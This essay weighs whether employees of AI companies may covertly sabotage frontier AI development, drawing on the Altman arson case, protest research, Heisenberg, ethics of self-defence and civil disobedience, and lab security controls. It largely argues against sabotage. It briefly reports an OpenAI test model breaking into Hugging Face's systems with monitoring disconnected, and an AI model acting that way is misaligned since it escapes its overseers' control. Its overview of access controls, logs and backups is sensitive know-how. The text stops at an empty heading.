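People who fear extinction are more likely to work for a company that takes the danger seriously. Sabotage by worried employees could therefore hit the most safety-minded company hardest, and that company would lose some of its influence over governments and the public. Alexander worries that if a company stopped voluntarily and then collapsed, others would treat it as a warning of what happens to anyone who listens to people predicting doom. The same worry applies to a company that collapses because of sabotage. He would rather have a large company lobby for a coordinated slowdown than leave the race.

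Safety staff need access to powerful models, and often use the same computers as the people making those models more capable. Damage to shared systems would interrupt both kinds of work. If the company then restricted access, a researcher studying how a model deceives its testers might lose more than an engineer whose work brings in revenue, because managers would make exceptions for the engineer first.

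Covert sabotage would also make it harder to tell what the AI itself was doing. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Reuters, which Alexander quotes, reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Investigators need to know whether a model or a person caused such an event. If employees were secretly damaging systems, a company could more easily dismiss a real warning as the work of a disgruntled engineer.

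Safety staff who stay in their jobs have some influence to lose. Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, imagines a reckless company with only ten employees seriously worried about AI escaping human control. He thinks they could gather concrete evidence of the danger, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and work on alignment. But their safeguards would have to use few resources, and they would have to avoid inconveniencing other staff. They could stay only while the company found it easier to let them work than to fire them.

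Some readers thought this was too optimistic. One said that almost every useful safeguard affects someone's work, though checking records of the company's own AI use after the event might barely disrupt anyone. Shlegeris had suggested that the group might get 3% of the company's computing power. The sceptical reader thought that ten people, who would be 1% of the staff in a company with 1,000 researchers, might get only 0.3%, but that they could still do useful work with it.

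If one of the ten committed sabotage and the company found out, managers would have reason to distrust the other nine and would find it easier to fire them than to let them work. Shlegeris says he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. Under the simple model, a careless company is the best target for sabotage if it leads the race, but it is also where losing a few worried insiders would probably do the most harm.

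None of these harms is certain, and an undiscovered saboteur would avoid some of them. But the benefit is also uncertain, and in the simple model it can't exceed the leading company's head start. An employee at a careful company has little reason to expect sabotage to reduce the risk, while one at a careless company has a better case, provided the next company is safer and the damage leaves safety work intact.

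### The consistency challenge and the attack on Altman's home

Critics who call the warnings insincere because nobody is bombing data centres assume that drastic acts would help. In an online debate about this consistency challenge, one participant warned people to be modest about predicting the effects of drastic measures, and gave the example of environmentalists who feared a real danger, opposed nuclear power and so made climate change worse.

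At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. They allege that he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack and threatened to burn it down, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Court documents quote him as writing about "our impending extinction".

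HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors allege he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes. The attack injured nobody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). At a July court appearance, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). These remain allegations, and a troubled person's conduct is little evidence of what logically follows from a fear of extinction.

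There is no sign that the attempt to burn down Altman's home slowed OpenAI. The company was still testing powerful unreleased models in July, when one of them hacked Hugging Face. According to a post that Alexander quotes, Altman said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused training after it. He didn't make clear how much training had stopped. Even so, an accident that showed what the technology could do led to a pause, which the attack apparently had not.

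The attack hurt campaigners against AI. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira says that the suspect had briefly joined the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI and left a couple of dozen messages. Nobody there had agreed with him, but prominent opponents treated his membership as damning evidence. Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, puts the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by 2050 at around 50% and condemns all lawless violence. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, thought Shapira shouldn't be blamed for another person's crime, but argued that violent language could contribute to such acts. Alioto also said that after Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, sent bombs through the post, nobody could ever credit any of his opinions.

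Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replies to the consistency challenge. He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because an AI built in one country could kill people in all the others. Closing one coal-fired power station has some lasting effect on climate change, because it leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, but he thinks closing one AI company only postpones the same disaster. He compares people who fear AI with those who feared the spread of nuclear weapons after 1945, who built an international system to restrict the weapons because that had a chance of working, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

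He also thinks that violence would damage the movement for such a ban. After the attack, he quoted supporters of faster AI development who had been taunting their opponents for not using force. He argues that they would be afraid to provoke violence if they thought it would slow AI, so their taunts are evidence that it helps their side. This is the weakest part of his reply, because people who taunt strangers online may be careless or may think nobody will take them seriously, and they could be wrong about who would benefit.

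Readers raised several other objections. One said that Yudkowsky had not distinguished the claim that violence achieves nothing from the weaker claim that other actions achieve more. Some suggested that an attack might deter executives, or draw attention to the danger as a hunger strike can. Others asked what people should do if rich technology companies prevented governments from passing the law he wants. One reader questioned his nuclear comparison because the restrictions came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Hard work may not have been enough without a disaster, or a near-disaster, to persuade governments.

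The objection about delay seems the most serious, because Yudkowsky's own solution takes time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that countries agree on an effective treaty before anyone builds superintelligence, and each extra month adds half a percentage point. A two-month delay would then add one point, so "slightly more time" would have some value, though Yudkowsky implies it has none. But the gain would disappear if the act made politicians less willing to work with the movement and lowered the original chance from 20% to 19%. Violence that kills or frightens people is very likely to have that effect. Undiscovered sabotage might not, so Yudkowsky's argument about public backlash is weaker against it, but his argument that other companies would take over the work still applies.

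By July, sabotage would also have put more political support at risk. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed that month's open letter on slowing automated AI development. Alexander notes that the corporate accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it too. He thought that even a non-binding letter would make a slowdown easier to propose to politicians. Executives who had just taken that position would find it harder to defend if employees were secretly damaging their companies for the same cause.

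### Evidence from protest movements

Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful, though he doesn't say which statistics. Part of the evidence comes from Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*. They combined 16 studies, with 4,598 participants, of how outsiders respond to a movement's methods. People were more supportive of nonviolent movements, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than a random person responding to a violent one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

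Orazani and colleagues found some evidence that nonviolence attracts support, but almost none that violence drives it away. In the studies that had a comparison group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Violence changed it by –0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true difference may be smaller than 0.25.

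These results don't apply well to an employee who secretly damages an AI project. The participants judged movements that made public demands, which a covert saboteur doesn't do. The studies measured outsiders' support, but the saboteur wants to delay the work and may not care what outsiders think. The full article also defines violence as intentionally inflicting physical harm on an opponent, and its list of nonviolent acts includes petitions, roadblocks and peaceful occupations. Secretly spoiling a company's software doesn't fit easily into either category. The findings are relevant mainly if someone exposes the saboteur, because the public would then have to decide whether to judge everyone who fears AI by that act.

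Campaigns to damage fossil-fuel equipment are a closer comparison. The Swedish activist Andreas Malm has argued that the climate movement needs sabotage because peaceful methods are too slow. Several scholars reply to him in *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (Martin, Christoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2024). One of them, Isak Svensson, argues that violence reduces the number of people willing to take part, makes alliances harder and discourages insiders from changing sides. He cites a study in which decentralised movements that took up violence succeeded in only 6.8% of conflicts. Another contributor, Alexei Anisin, is more open to the possibility that riots and sabotage sometimes help and wants more research on them.

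Malm's example shows how hard the effects of sabotage are to measure. He took part in a campaign that let down the tyres of large cars in wealthy parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why. He reports that many owners were furious but, as Brian Martin points out, he doesn't say whether any bought smaller cars afterwards. The effects of sabotaging AI would be even harder to measure, because nobody can observe the catastrophe the act was supposed to prevent.

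Research on whole movements is also mixed. Chenoweth (2023) concludes in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* that organised armed violence seems to reduce a peaceful movement's chance of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, are less clear. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner found in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence* that outsiders were more willing to support violence when a movement had tried peaceful methods first and failed. A saboteur might hope for the same sympathy, but would find it difficult to claim that peaceful methods had failed in a year when the companies' own leaders began asking for a slowdown.

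### Heisenberg and the German bomb

The best-known claim that an insider slowed a dangerous project concerns Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg exaggerated the difficulty of building a bomb so that the government would not commit serious resources to it. In June 1942 Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the work continued as a fairly small research effort aimed mainly at building a reactor. If Powers is right, Heisenberg obstructed the project by giving discouraging advice, without needing to damage anything.

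Many historians doubt this. In 1945 British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb. He then gave his colleagues an estimate of the uranium a bomb would need that was far too high. Critics think this shows he had never worked out the physics properly. His defenders point out that he gave a much better explanation about a week later, which could mean that he had understood more than he let on.

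The other scientists disagreed about their motives. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested at Farm Hall that the physicists had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, said he didn't believe it. After the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr drafted letters to Heisenberg about their 1941 meeting in occupied Copenhagen, but never sent them. Bohr recalled that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

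The German failure also has a simpler explanation. The historian Mark Walker has stressed that the German army had concluded by early 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. The American project eventually employed more than 100,000 people, and Germany could hardly have mounted anything similar while fighting on several fronts. Heisenberg may have had mixed feelings about the bomb, but they may not have made much difference.

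Even on Powers's account, Heisenberg had an advantage few AI researchers have, because the German government relied on a few physicists to tell it what was possible. His supposed obstruction also did nothing to delay the first atomic bomb. The United States was ahead, and it had started its project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Since any German reluctance was secret, it gave the Americans no reason to slow down. Holding back could have kept the bomb from Hitler, an enormous benefit. But an AI employee who expects any company's superintelligence to kill everyone needs to delay whichever company is ahead.

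## Whether sabotage could be morally justified

Few people would blame Heisenberg if he had misled Hitler's government to keep it from getting an atomic bomb. An AI employee who misled managers in the same way would be harder to defend. The employee took the job freely, can leave it, and works mostly with people who are trying to do some good. So even if sabotage would lower the risk of extinction, the employee needs a reason that justifies deceiving colleagues and wrecking their work.

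### Duties to the employer and colleagues

Commenters on *OpenAI employees* disagreed about what a person promises by taking a job. The post's main critic thought that every contract has an unwritten clause assuring each side that the agreement isn't a trap, and that people who ignore this clause are hard to deal with because others have to check everything they do. The critic also rejected the excuse that slowing OpenAI down would be good for its employees, arguing that secretly harming people is dishonourable even when it's for their own benefit, however severe the disagreement.

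One reader disagreed, replying that people write contracts so that they don't have to rely on unspoken expectations. This reader felt bound by particular promises, such as telling a manager that a project would be finished that week, and felt more loyal to the team than to the company. The reader asked whether an excellent engineer at OpenAI would act dishonourably by accepting promotion to a management job they were worse at. Hardly anyone would say so, which suggests that employees don't owe a company the greatest contribution they could make.

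The critic pointed out that some companies discuss their mission with every recruit, so their staff accept the mission as well as their tasks. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AI smarter than humans benefits all of humanity. An employee who thinks the company is endangering humanity can claim to be more loyal to that mission than the chief executive. This answers a charge of disloyalty well, but it doesn't excuse deceit, because the employee could make the same complaint openly.

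The narrow view of contracts may excuse an employee who works without enthusiasm, but not one who secretly undoes the work, because an employment contract is, on any reading, at least an agreement to do some work. An open work-to-rule breaks neither the written terms nor the unwritten clause, since managers know what they are getting and can respond. An employee probably can't hold back more effort than this and remain honest.

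People usually escape a promise to do harmful work by leaving the job. One reader thought that someone with no honourable way out would face a hard choice between doing good and being trustworthy, but that OpenAI's staff can resign. Prisoners whom Nazi Germany forced to make weapons had promised nothing and couldn't leave, so they wronged nobody by making defective ones. An AI engineer who stays to commit sabotage keeps access that the company granted in good faith. Undercover police officers and wartime spies also abuse trust, but they act for an institution that can authorise, limit and review what they do.

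The post's author replied that OpenAI's leaders had broken the bargain first. They had presented the company as an open, philanthropic project for everyone's benefit, then turned it into a business and taken on military work. If staff had given years of effort under false pretences, they owed the leaders little. The critic accepted this as a legitimate point but thought a post proposing sabotage should have included it.

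It is less clear how much a broken bargain permits. In contract law, a serious breach by one side generally lets the other end the contract and claim compensation, but it doesn't let them secretly damage the first side's property. Similarly, a broken promise by the leaders could release an employee from the duty to do the job, but not from the duty to be honest with colleagues who broke no promise. Someone who joined OpenAI already knowing about the changes can't rely on this complaint either.

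These duties have exceptions. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding. Whether extinction risk creates a similar exception depends on when a person may harm some people to protect others.

### Whether the company is an unjust threat

Someone who sees a gunman about to shoot a stranger may knock him down, even though hitting people is normally wrong. Philosophers usually accept such an act if the threat is unjust, the harm is necessary to stop it and proportionate to it, and the defender has a reasonable prospect of success. (Courts apply their own tests.)

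AI researchers, unlike the gunman, don't want to kill anybody, but a threat can be unjust even if nobody intends harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control by chance and heads for a pedestrian. He argues that the pedestrian may defend herself even if this kills the driver, because the driver chose an activity that can endanger others. Other philosophers think the driver is merely unlucky and keeps the normal right not to be harmed. An AI company that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone imposes a far greater risk than any careful driver does. But the pedestrian can see the car coming, whereas nobody yet knows whether a particular AI project will kill anyone.

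The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the companies are acting wrongly whatever their intentions. He imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the offer with Altman's then-pending decision about releasing GPT-5, and notes that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people.

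The cases differ in two other ways. Nobody has reliable odds for a catastrophe from an AI release, and both the possible benefit and the possible loss are far larger than in the taxi. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The size of the benefit could count the other way, since people accept dangerous operations when they have enough to gain, but a surgeon who thinks an operation is worthwhile still needs the patient's consent.

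Häggström doesn't think medicine's rule of informed consent can simply be applied to large engineering projects, and nobody can ask 8 billion people individually for their consent. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would end, but without a veto, some people would bear risks they had refused. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this in 2025. He thinks that developing advanced AI without such consent is an injustice against everybody, even if nobody dies, because it would transform work and the rest of society.

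People might not need to give explicit consent to a very small risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for AI's benefits, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström doesn't state his, but says it is far below the present danger, which he puts at 10% or more. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%.

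This is a good case that building such AI wrongs people, provided the danger is nearly as great as some of the staff believe. It doesn't follow that an employee may secretly sabotage the work, and Häggström himself recommends regulation, international agreements and public pressure. His point about consent also applies to saboteurs. Someone who delays the leading company may hand the lead to another, and the people whose lives are at stake haven't agreed to that either. The saboteur could answer that delay only keeps the world as it is, which is fair if AI development slows everywhere, but not if the sabotage changes which company builds such AI first.

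### Necessity, proportionality and success

A defender may not use force if a milder method would stop the attack, so an employee has to compare sabotage with objecting, refusing, resigning and whistleblowing. The worst dangers from AI may be years away, which would normally leave time for gentler methods. But a captive whose kidnapper plans to kill her next week may use force today if today is her only chance to escape. Similarly, people who think that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed can argue that their last chance to act will come well before anybody dies.

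That answers the complaint that it is too early to act, but the employee still has to show that gentler methods would achieve less. In the earlier calculation, sabotage removes a thousandth of a 10% risk and saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If a public resignation would remove nine ten-thousandths of the risk, it would save 720,000. Only the difference of 80,000 lives could then justify the extra deceit and damage. That is still a large number, but to rely on it the employee would have to distinguish the effect of sabotage from that of resignation, and nobody can measure either.

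Proportionality is easier to satisfy. A threat doesn't have to be certain to justify force. If a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and points it at a stranger, a bystander may use considerable force against him, even though the stranger would probably survive one pull of the trigger. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a small chance of extinction could justify destroying some of a company's property, if that would reduce the risk.

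Harm to bystanders is harder to justify. Self-defence can justify pushing a gunman over, but not pulling a passer-by into the line of fire. Damage to an AI company could harm a hospital that relies on its software, and cleaners and accountants who have no part in training models could lose their jobs. Managers might also blame the wrong engineer, because a saboteur who stays hidden leaves colleagues under suspicion.

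Many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but would accept it to save a million. Extinction would exceed any such threshold. But sabotage would only slightly change the probability of extinction, which brings back the worry about fanatical reasoning. Häggström takes expected death tolls very seriously but is unwilling to declare a risk forbidden on that basis alone. A saboteur who used expected death tolls to justify hurting bystanders would have to trust them much more than he does.

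The doubts about replacement and rival companies matter most for the prospect of success. A small chance of success needn't rule out an act that harms hardly anyone. But sabotage could also raise the risk of extinction, and an act that is almost as likely to raise the risk as to lower it is harder to justify. Some philosophers make an exception for hopeless resistance, because victims who fight back can defend their dignity even if they can't save their lives. An anonymous saboteur can hardly claim this exception, since nobody would know that anyone had resisted.

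### Civil and uncivil disobedience

An employee who can't show that sabotage is necessary, or likely to work, might appeal instead to the tradition of civil disobedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the American philosopher John Rawls, whose account is the most widely accepted, defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. In his account, protesters accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the rule of law in general. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which leaves the decision with the majority.

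Secret sabotage fails most of these tests:

| Test | Open refusal to work | Leak acknowledged afterwards | Secret sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | Yes, if sincere | Yes, if sincere | Yes, if sincere |
| Public | Yes | Only after the event | No |
| Non-violent | Yes | Yes | Disputed, if it damages property |
| Accepts the consequences | Yes | Only if the leaker submits to arrest | No |
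| Seeks to persuade | Usually | Yes | No |

Open refusal passes all these tests but usually breaks no law, so it is conscientious objection rather than civil disobedience. Secretly avoiding the work is closer to what philosophers call conscientious evasion, as when a man who opposes a war hides from the draft instead of refusing to serve and facing arrest.

Some of Rawls's tests are controversial. Edward Snowden secretly copied documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, but several scholars count this as civil disobedience because he later took responsibility, identifying himself and explaining his reasons. Some also count minor property damage as non-violent when it clearly expresses the protesters' message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Others think it unreasonable to expect people to accept very long prison sentences.

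A saboteur could therefore try to qualify by confessing later. But the pacifists are mainly protesting, whereas a saboteur is mainly trying to delay a project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places sabotage under "uncivil disobedience", a loose category of principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. Classifying an act this way does not settle whether it is wrong.

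In *A Duty to Resist*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2018) argues that some uncivil acts are right, and that people can even have a duty to commit them. Bertram (2018) notes in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* that Rawls's view presupposes a nearly just society in which some serious violations still occur. Delmas wants an account that applies to all societies. She starts from four principles that philosophers normally use to explain why people should obey the law: the duty to support justice, fairness, the Samaritan duty to help people in peril, and the obligations of belonging to a political community. In her view, each can also require people to disobey when they face injustice. The target of their disobedience can be a private body such as a corporation.

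The Samaritan duty fits extinction risk best, since everyone is in peril and the employee may be unusually well placed to help. But Delmas writes about injustice, so the employee must also show that the risk is unjust. She distinguishes harm that individuals deliberately inflict from structural injustice, which is the unintended result of social processes that rest on unacceptable values or beliefs. Nobody at an AI company is known to want extinction, but a race in which each company endangers the public for fear of losing could count as structural injustice. Häggström's complaint about the lack of consent supports this reading.

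Even then, the duty Delmas describes gives sabotage only limited support. She says that other considerations can outweigh it, that people have discretion over when and how to fulfil it, and that it doesn't demand heroic sacrifice. But it rules out doing nothing when this amounts to supporting an unjust status quo. A worried employee who accepts this has to do something, but open refusal or whistleblowing would be enough.

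Many of her examples also involve people whom the political system had shut out. British suffragettes smashed shop windows when women couldn't vote. People who break the law to shelter undocumented migrants often have to do so secretly, because publicity would expose the migrants. AI researchers are well paid and sought after, and journalists and legislators want to hear from them. If they kept sabotage secret, they would mostly be protecting themselves and their chance of success.

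A rule that permitted sabotage by everyone who was sincerely afraid would also permit it by people whose fears were mistaken. It would let people who feared poisoning destroy genetically modified crops, for example, although major scientific reviews have found the crops on the market as safe to eat as conventional ones. The French activist José Bové has led a group of more than 6,000 people who vowed to destroy such crops. Delmas describes his activism as uncivil disobedience against environmental and labour injustice.

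### The unilateralist's curse

Sincere mistakes become more dangerous when many people can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want to serve the common good. Each member can take some step without the others' agreement, and each estimates its value with some error. A harmful step goes ahead if just one member overrates it badly enough. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate rather than the average.

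Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile, and *N* the number of people who could take it. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so:

chance that at least one person makes it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that sabotage is warranted. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

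| Employees | Each person's chance of error | Chance that at least one errs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The risk in a company of 1,000 would fall to 1% only if each employee were a hundred times less likely to make the mistake. The chance that somebody actually commits sabotage is lower, because many people who thought it justified would be afraid or unable to do it. If only one in ten of them went ahead, the 63% would fall to about 10%.

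The same problem arises when a project needs everyone's cooperation, so that anyone can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. The most pessimistic person decides whether such a project goes ahead. A saboteur is therefore likely to be more pessimistic than nearly all their colleagues, which gives the saboteur a reason to doubt their own judgement.

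Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could do this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but a saboteur can't discuss the plan widely without giving it away. They could also raise their standard of proof. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should do so whenever they estimate the action's value to be positive. If two people can act, each should wait until their estimate is 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

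People could instead defer to the law or to a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they could imagine one and act only if they expect it to pass. Nothing suggests that most employees of any AI company would vote for sabotage. But Bostrom and colleagues recognise a moral case for giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. People who want a slowdown might still oppose secret damage, so a saboteur who relied on those polls would be guessing whether the public approved of the method.

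The 63% figure also assumes that employees make mistakes independently. Colleagues read the same documents and talk to one another, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the 1,000 employees formed 50 groups of 20, and everyone in a group always reached the same conclusion, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. But a mistake would be harder to notice, because the 19 colleagues who agreed with the saboteur would add no independent evidence.

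A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied those around them have often done great good, such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, so adding a rule of conformity would mostly hold back progress.

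Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have had good effects in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, although the wider public might have voted for the leak. One reader of the forum post added that many of those who kept quiet were involved in what the papers revealed, so they weren't considering only the common good. AI-company employees who own shares in their company have a similar conflict of interest, so their reluctance to obstruct it is weaker evidence against sabotage than the model implies.

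However, these heroes are poor models for a saboteur. Ellsberg gave people information, then surrendered and stood trial. Tubman broke the law in secret, but the people she led had chosen to escape, and her mistakes couldn't have endangered the whole world. Another reader of the post thought acting alone might be good until technology made it possible for one mistake to end everything.

The best reply for the saboteur is that the leaders of AI companies act unilaterally too. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by William Saunders, describes how OpenAI planned to decide whether a dangerous model was safe enough to release while he worked there on alignment. A safety group would give advice, but the chief executive would make the main decision, and the public would have no vote. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model, and the harm of doing so equals one standard deviation of the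 error in their estimates. Each company has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the model worthwhile, but the chance that at least one builds it is about 58%, because the most optimistic company decides for everyone.

This reply shows that an employee who obeys the company isn't deferring to society's judgement, because society hasn't made one. But a saboteur who overrides the chief executive is also deciding for everyone else, and the other four companies can still build the model. American biologists dealt with a similar problem in 1974 by agreeing to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. Both those who wanted to go ahead and those who were afraid gave up the right to decide alone. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

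### Rules for people who may be wrong

In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky gave a psychological reason to distrust such decisions. He argued that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing that they were serving their group, so when someone concludes that cheating or violence would be for the common good, the reasoning may be corrupt even though it feels sound. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". He accepted that breaking a moral rule could in principle have the best consequences, but thought that humans would do better to keep the rule even when an exception seemed justified. Nobody in real life can have the certainty, stipulated in some philosophical thought experiments, that killing one person will save five.

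A grudge or a wish to be a hero could make sabotage look more useful to an AI employee than it is. Executives' motives may distort their judgment too. An executive who decides that they personally must win the race to superintelligence for humanity's sake has reached the type of conclusion Yudkowsky warns about.

Someone defending *OpenAI employees* argued that the company's leaders had broken the bargain first. The defender compared the relationship to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well over time if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short term by betraying the other. On this argument, Altman had betrayed OpenAI's mission, so he deserved the same in return. Another reader replied that when players sometimes betray by accident, cooperating with someone feels like suffering one betrayal after another. If both players always retaliate, a single accident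 can start a long series of reprisals that each blames on the other.

Yudkowsky's argument can't justify a complete ban on breaking rules for a cause, because such a ban would also have ruled out Harriet Tubman's rescues of enslaved people. The argument is most persuasive when people have an honest alternative, as employees of AI companies do.

Saunders had similar worries about biased and mistaken judgement, and responded with eight principles. He wrote them mainly for people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly most things a human can. He wanted them to limit the damage if the people following them were misinformed or manipulated. Under his principles, people making high-risk decisions should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and should at least involve someone without a conflict of interest. They shouldn't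 impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, and that independent reviewers should check the case.

A secret saboteur would break both rules. No one else would have authorized the act, and no independent reviewer could examine the case for it. The evidence would also be too weak. If sabotage could either lower the risk or raise it by the same amount, a tenfold margin would require about a 91% chance of lowering it, far more than the 51% that was enough in the earlier expected-value calculation. The same standard would forbid much of what AI companies do, so an employer can't fairly apply it to a saboteur and ignore it in the company's own decisions.

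Saunders also discusses sabotage directly, as a possible alternative to a race between countries. His examples are the wartime attacks in occupied Norway on the production of heavy water, which Germany could have used in nuclear research, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He wouldn't condone similar acts against AI today, or by anyone other than a government, and even a government would need to be facing someone who was behaving recklessly. Governments can be reckless too, but courts, legislatures and voters can sometimes hold them to account, and another of his principles is to avoid giving power to people who answer to nobody.

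He advises that leaving is the safest default for someone who sees bad decisions going uncorrected and no longer trusts the people in charge. He resigned from OpenAI himself after he felt that its leaders had ignored him when he proposed changes.

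## How company security limits a single employee

Company security limits how much damage a single employee can do, and how long the damage lasts, if they ignore Saunders's advice and stay to obstruct the work. AI companies built most of this security to keep out thieves and foreign spies.

### The main controls

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that many of the important protections in AI security are ones every security team uses, such as access controls, continuous monitoring and several layers of defence. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

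Access controls keep most employees out of most systems. Someone who works on a chatbot's website doesn't need to open the files of a model in training, so a well-run company doesn't let them. In October 2024 Anthropic published a general description of its planned controls, many of which it already had. Employees would get permissions to suit their role. To access model weights, they would have to give a reason and get approval, and the access would be temporary and as narrow as the task allowed.

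Requiring a second person's approval also reduces the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one wrongly favoured sabotage was 63%. If a harmful step also needs the agreement of an equally error-prone colleague who judges independently, the chance falls to one in a million for each employee and about 0.1% for the whole company. Colleagues who share the same fears don't judge independently, so the real reduction would be smaller.

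Anthropic also planned to require a colleague to review changes to the code that runs its live systems. Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes, which are far more common than sabotage, but a change that would ruin a training run is a problem whether or not its author intended the damage.

Logs record who opened, changed or copied something. Investigators can use them to find the cause of a failure, undo the damage and clear innocent colleagues. Companies also limit how much data can leave their systems. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes an attempt to copy them easier to notice or block.

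Backups do more than any other measure to make damage temporary. During a training run, the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If engineers discover damage during a 100-day run and can resume from a sound checkpoint with two days of work lost, the sabotage has set the run back by 2% and can delay the frontier by two days at most. Backups help only after somebody notices the problem, so companies also regularly compare their systems with a version they know to be good.

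In the one well-known report of an insider damaging AI training, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US government research programme, discusses the case and warns that even junior insiders could substantially threaten AI models, though it notes how little is known about what happened. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern and that the interference had not affected its commercial services or its large language models. The company had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but it continued to train and release models. Nothing published suggests that the intern feared AI would cause human extinction.

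### RAND's five security levels

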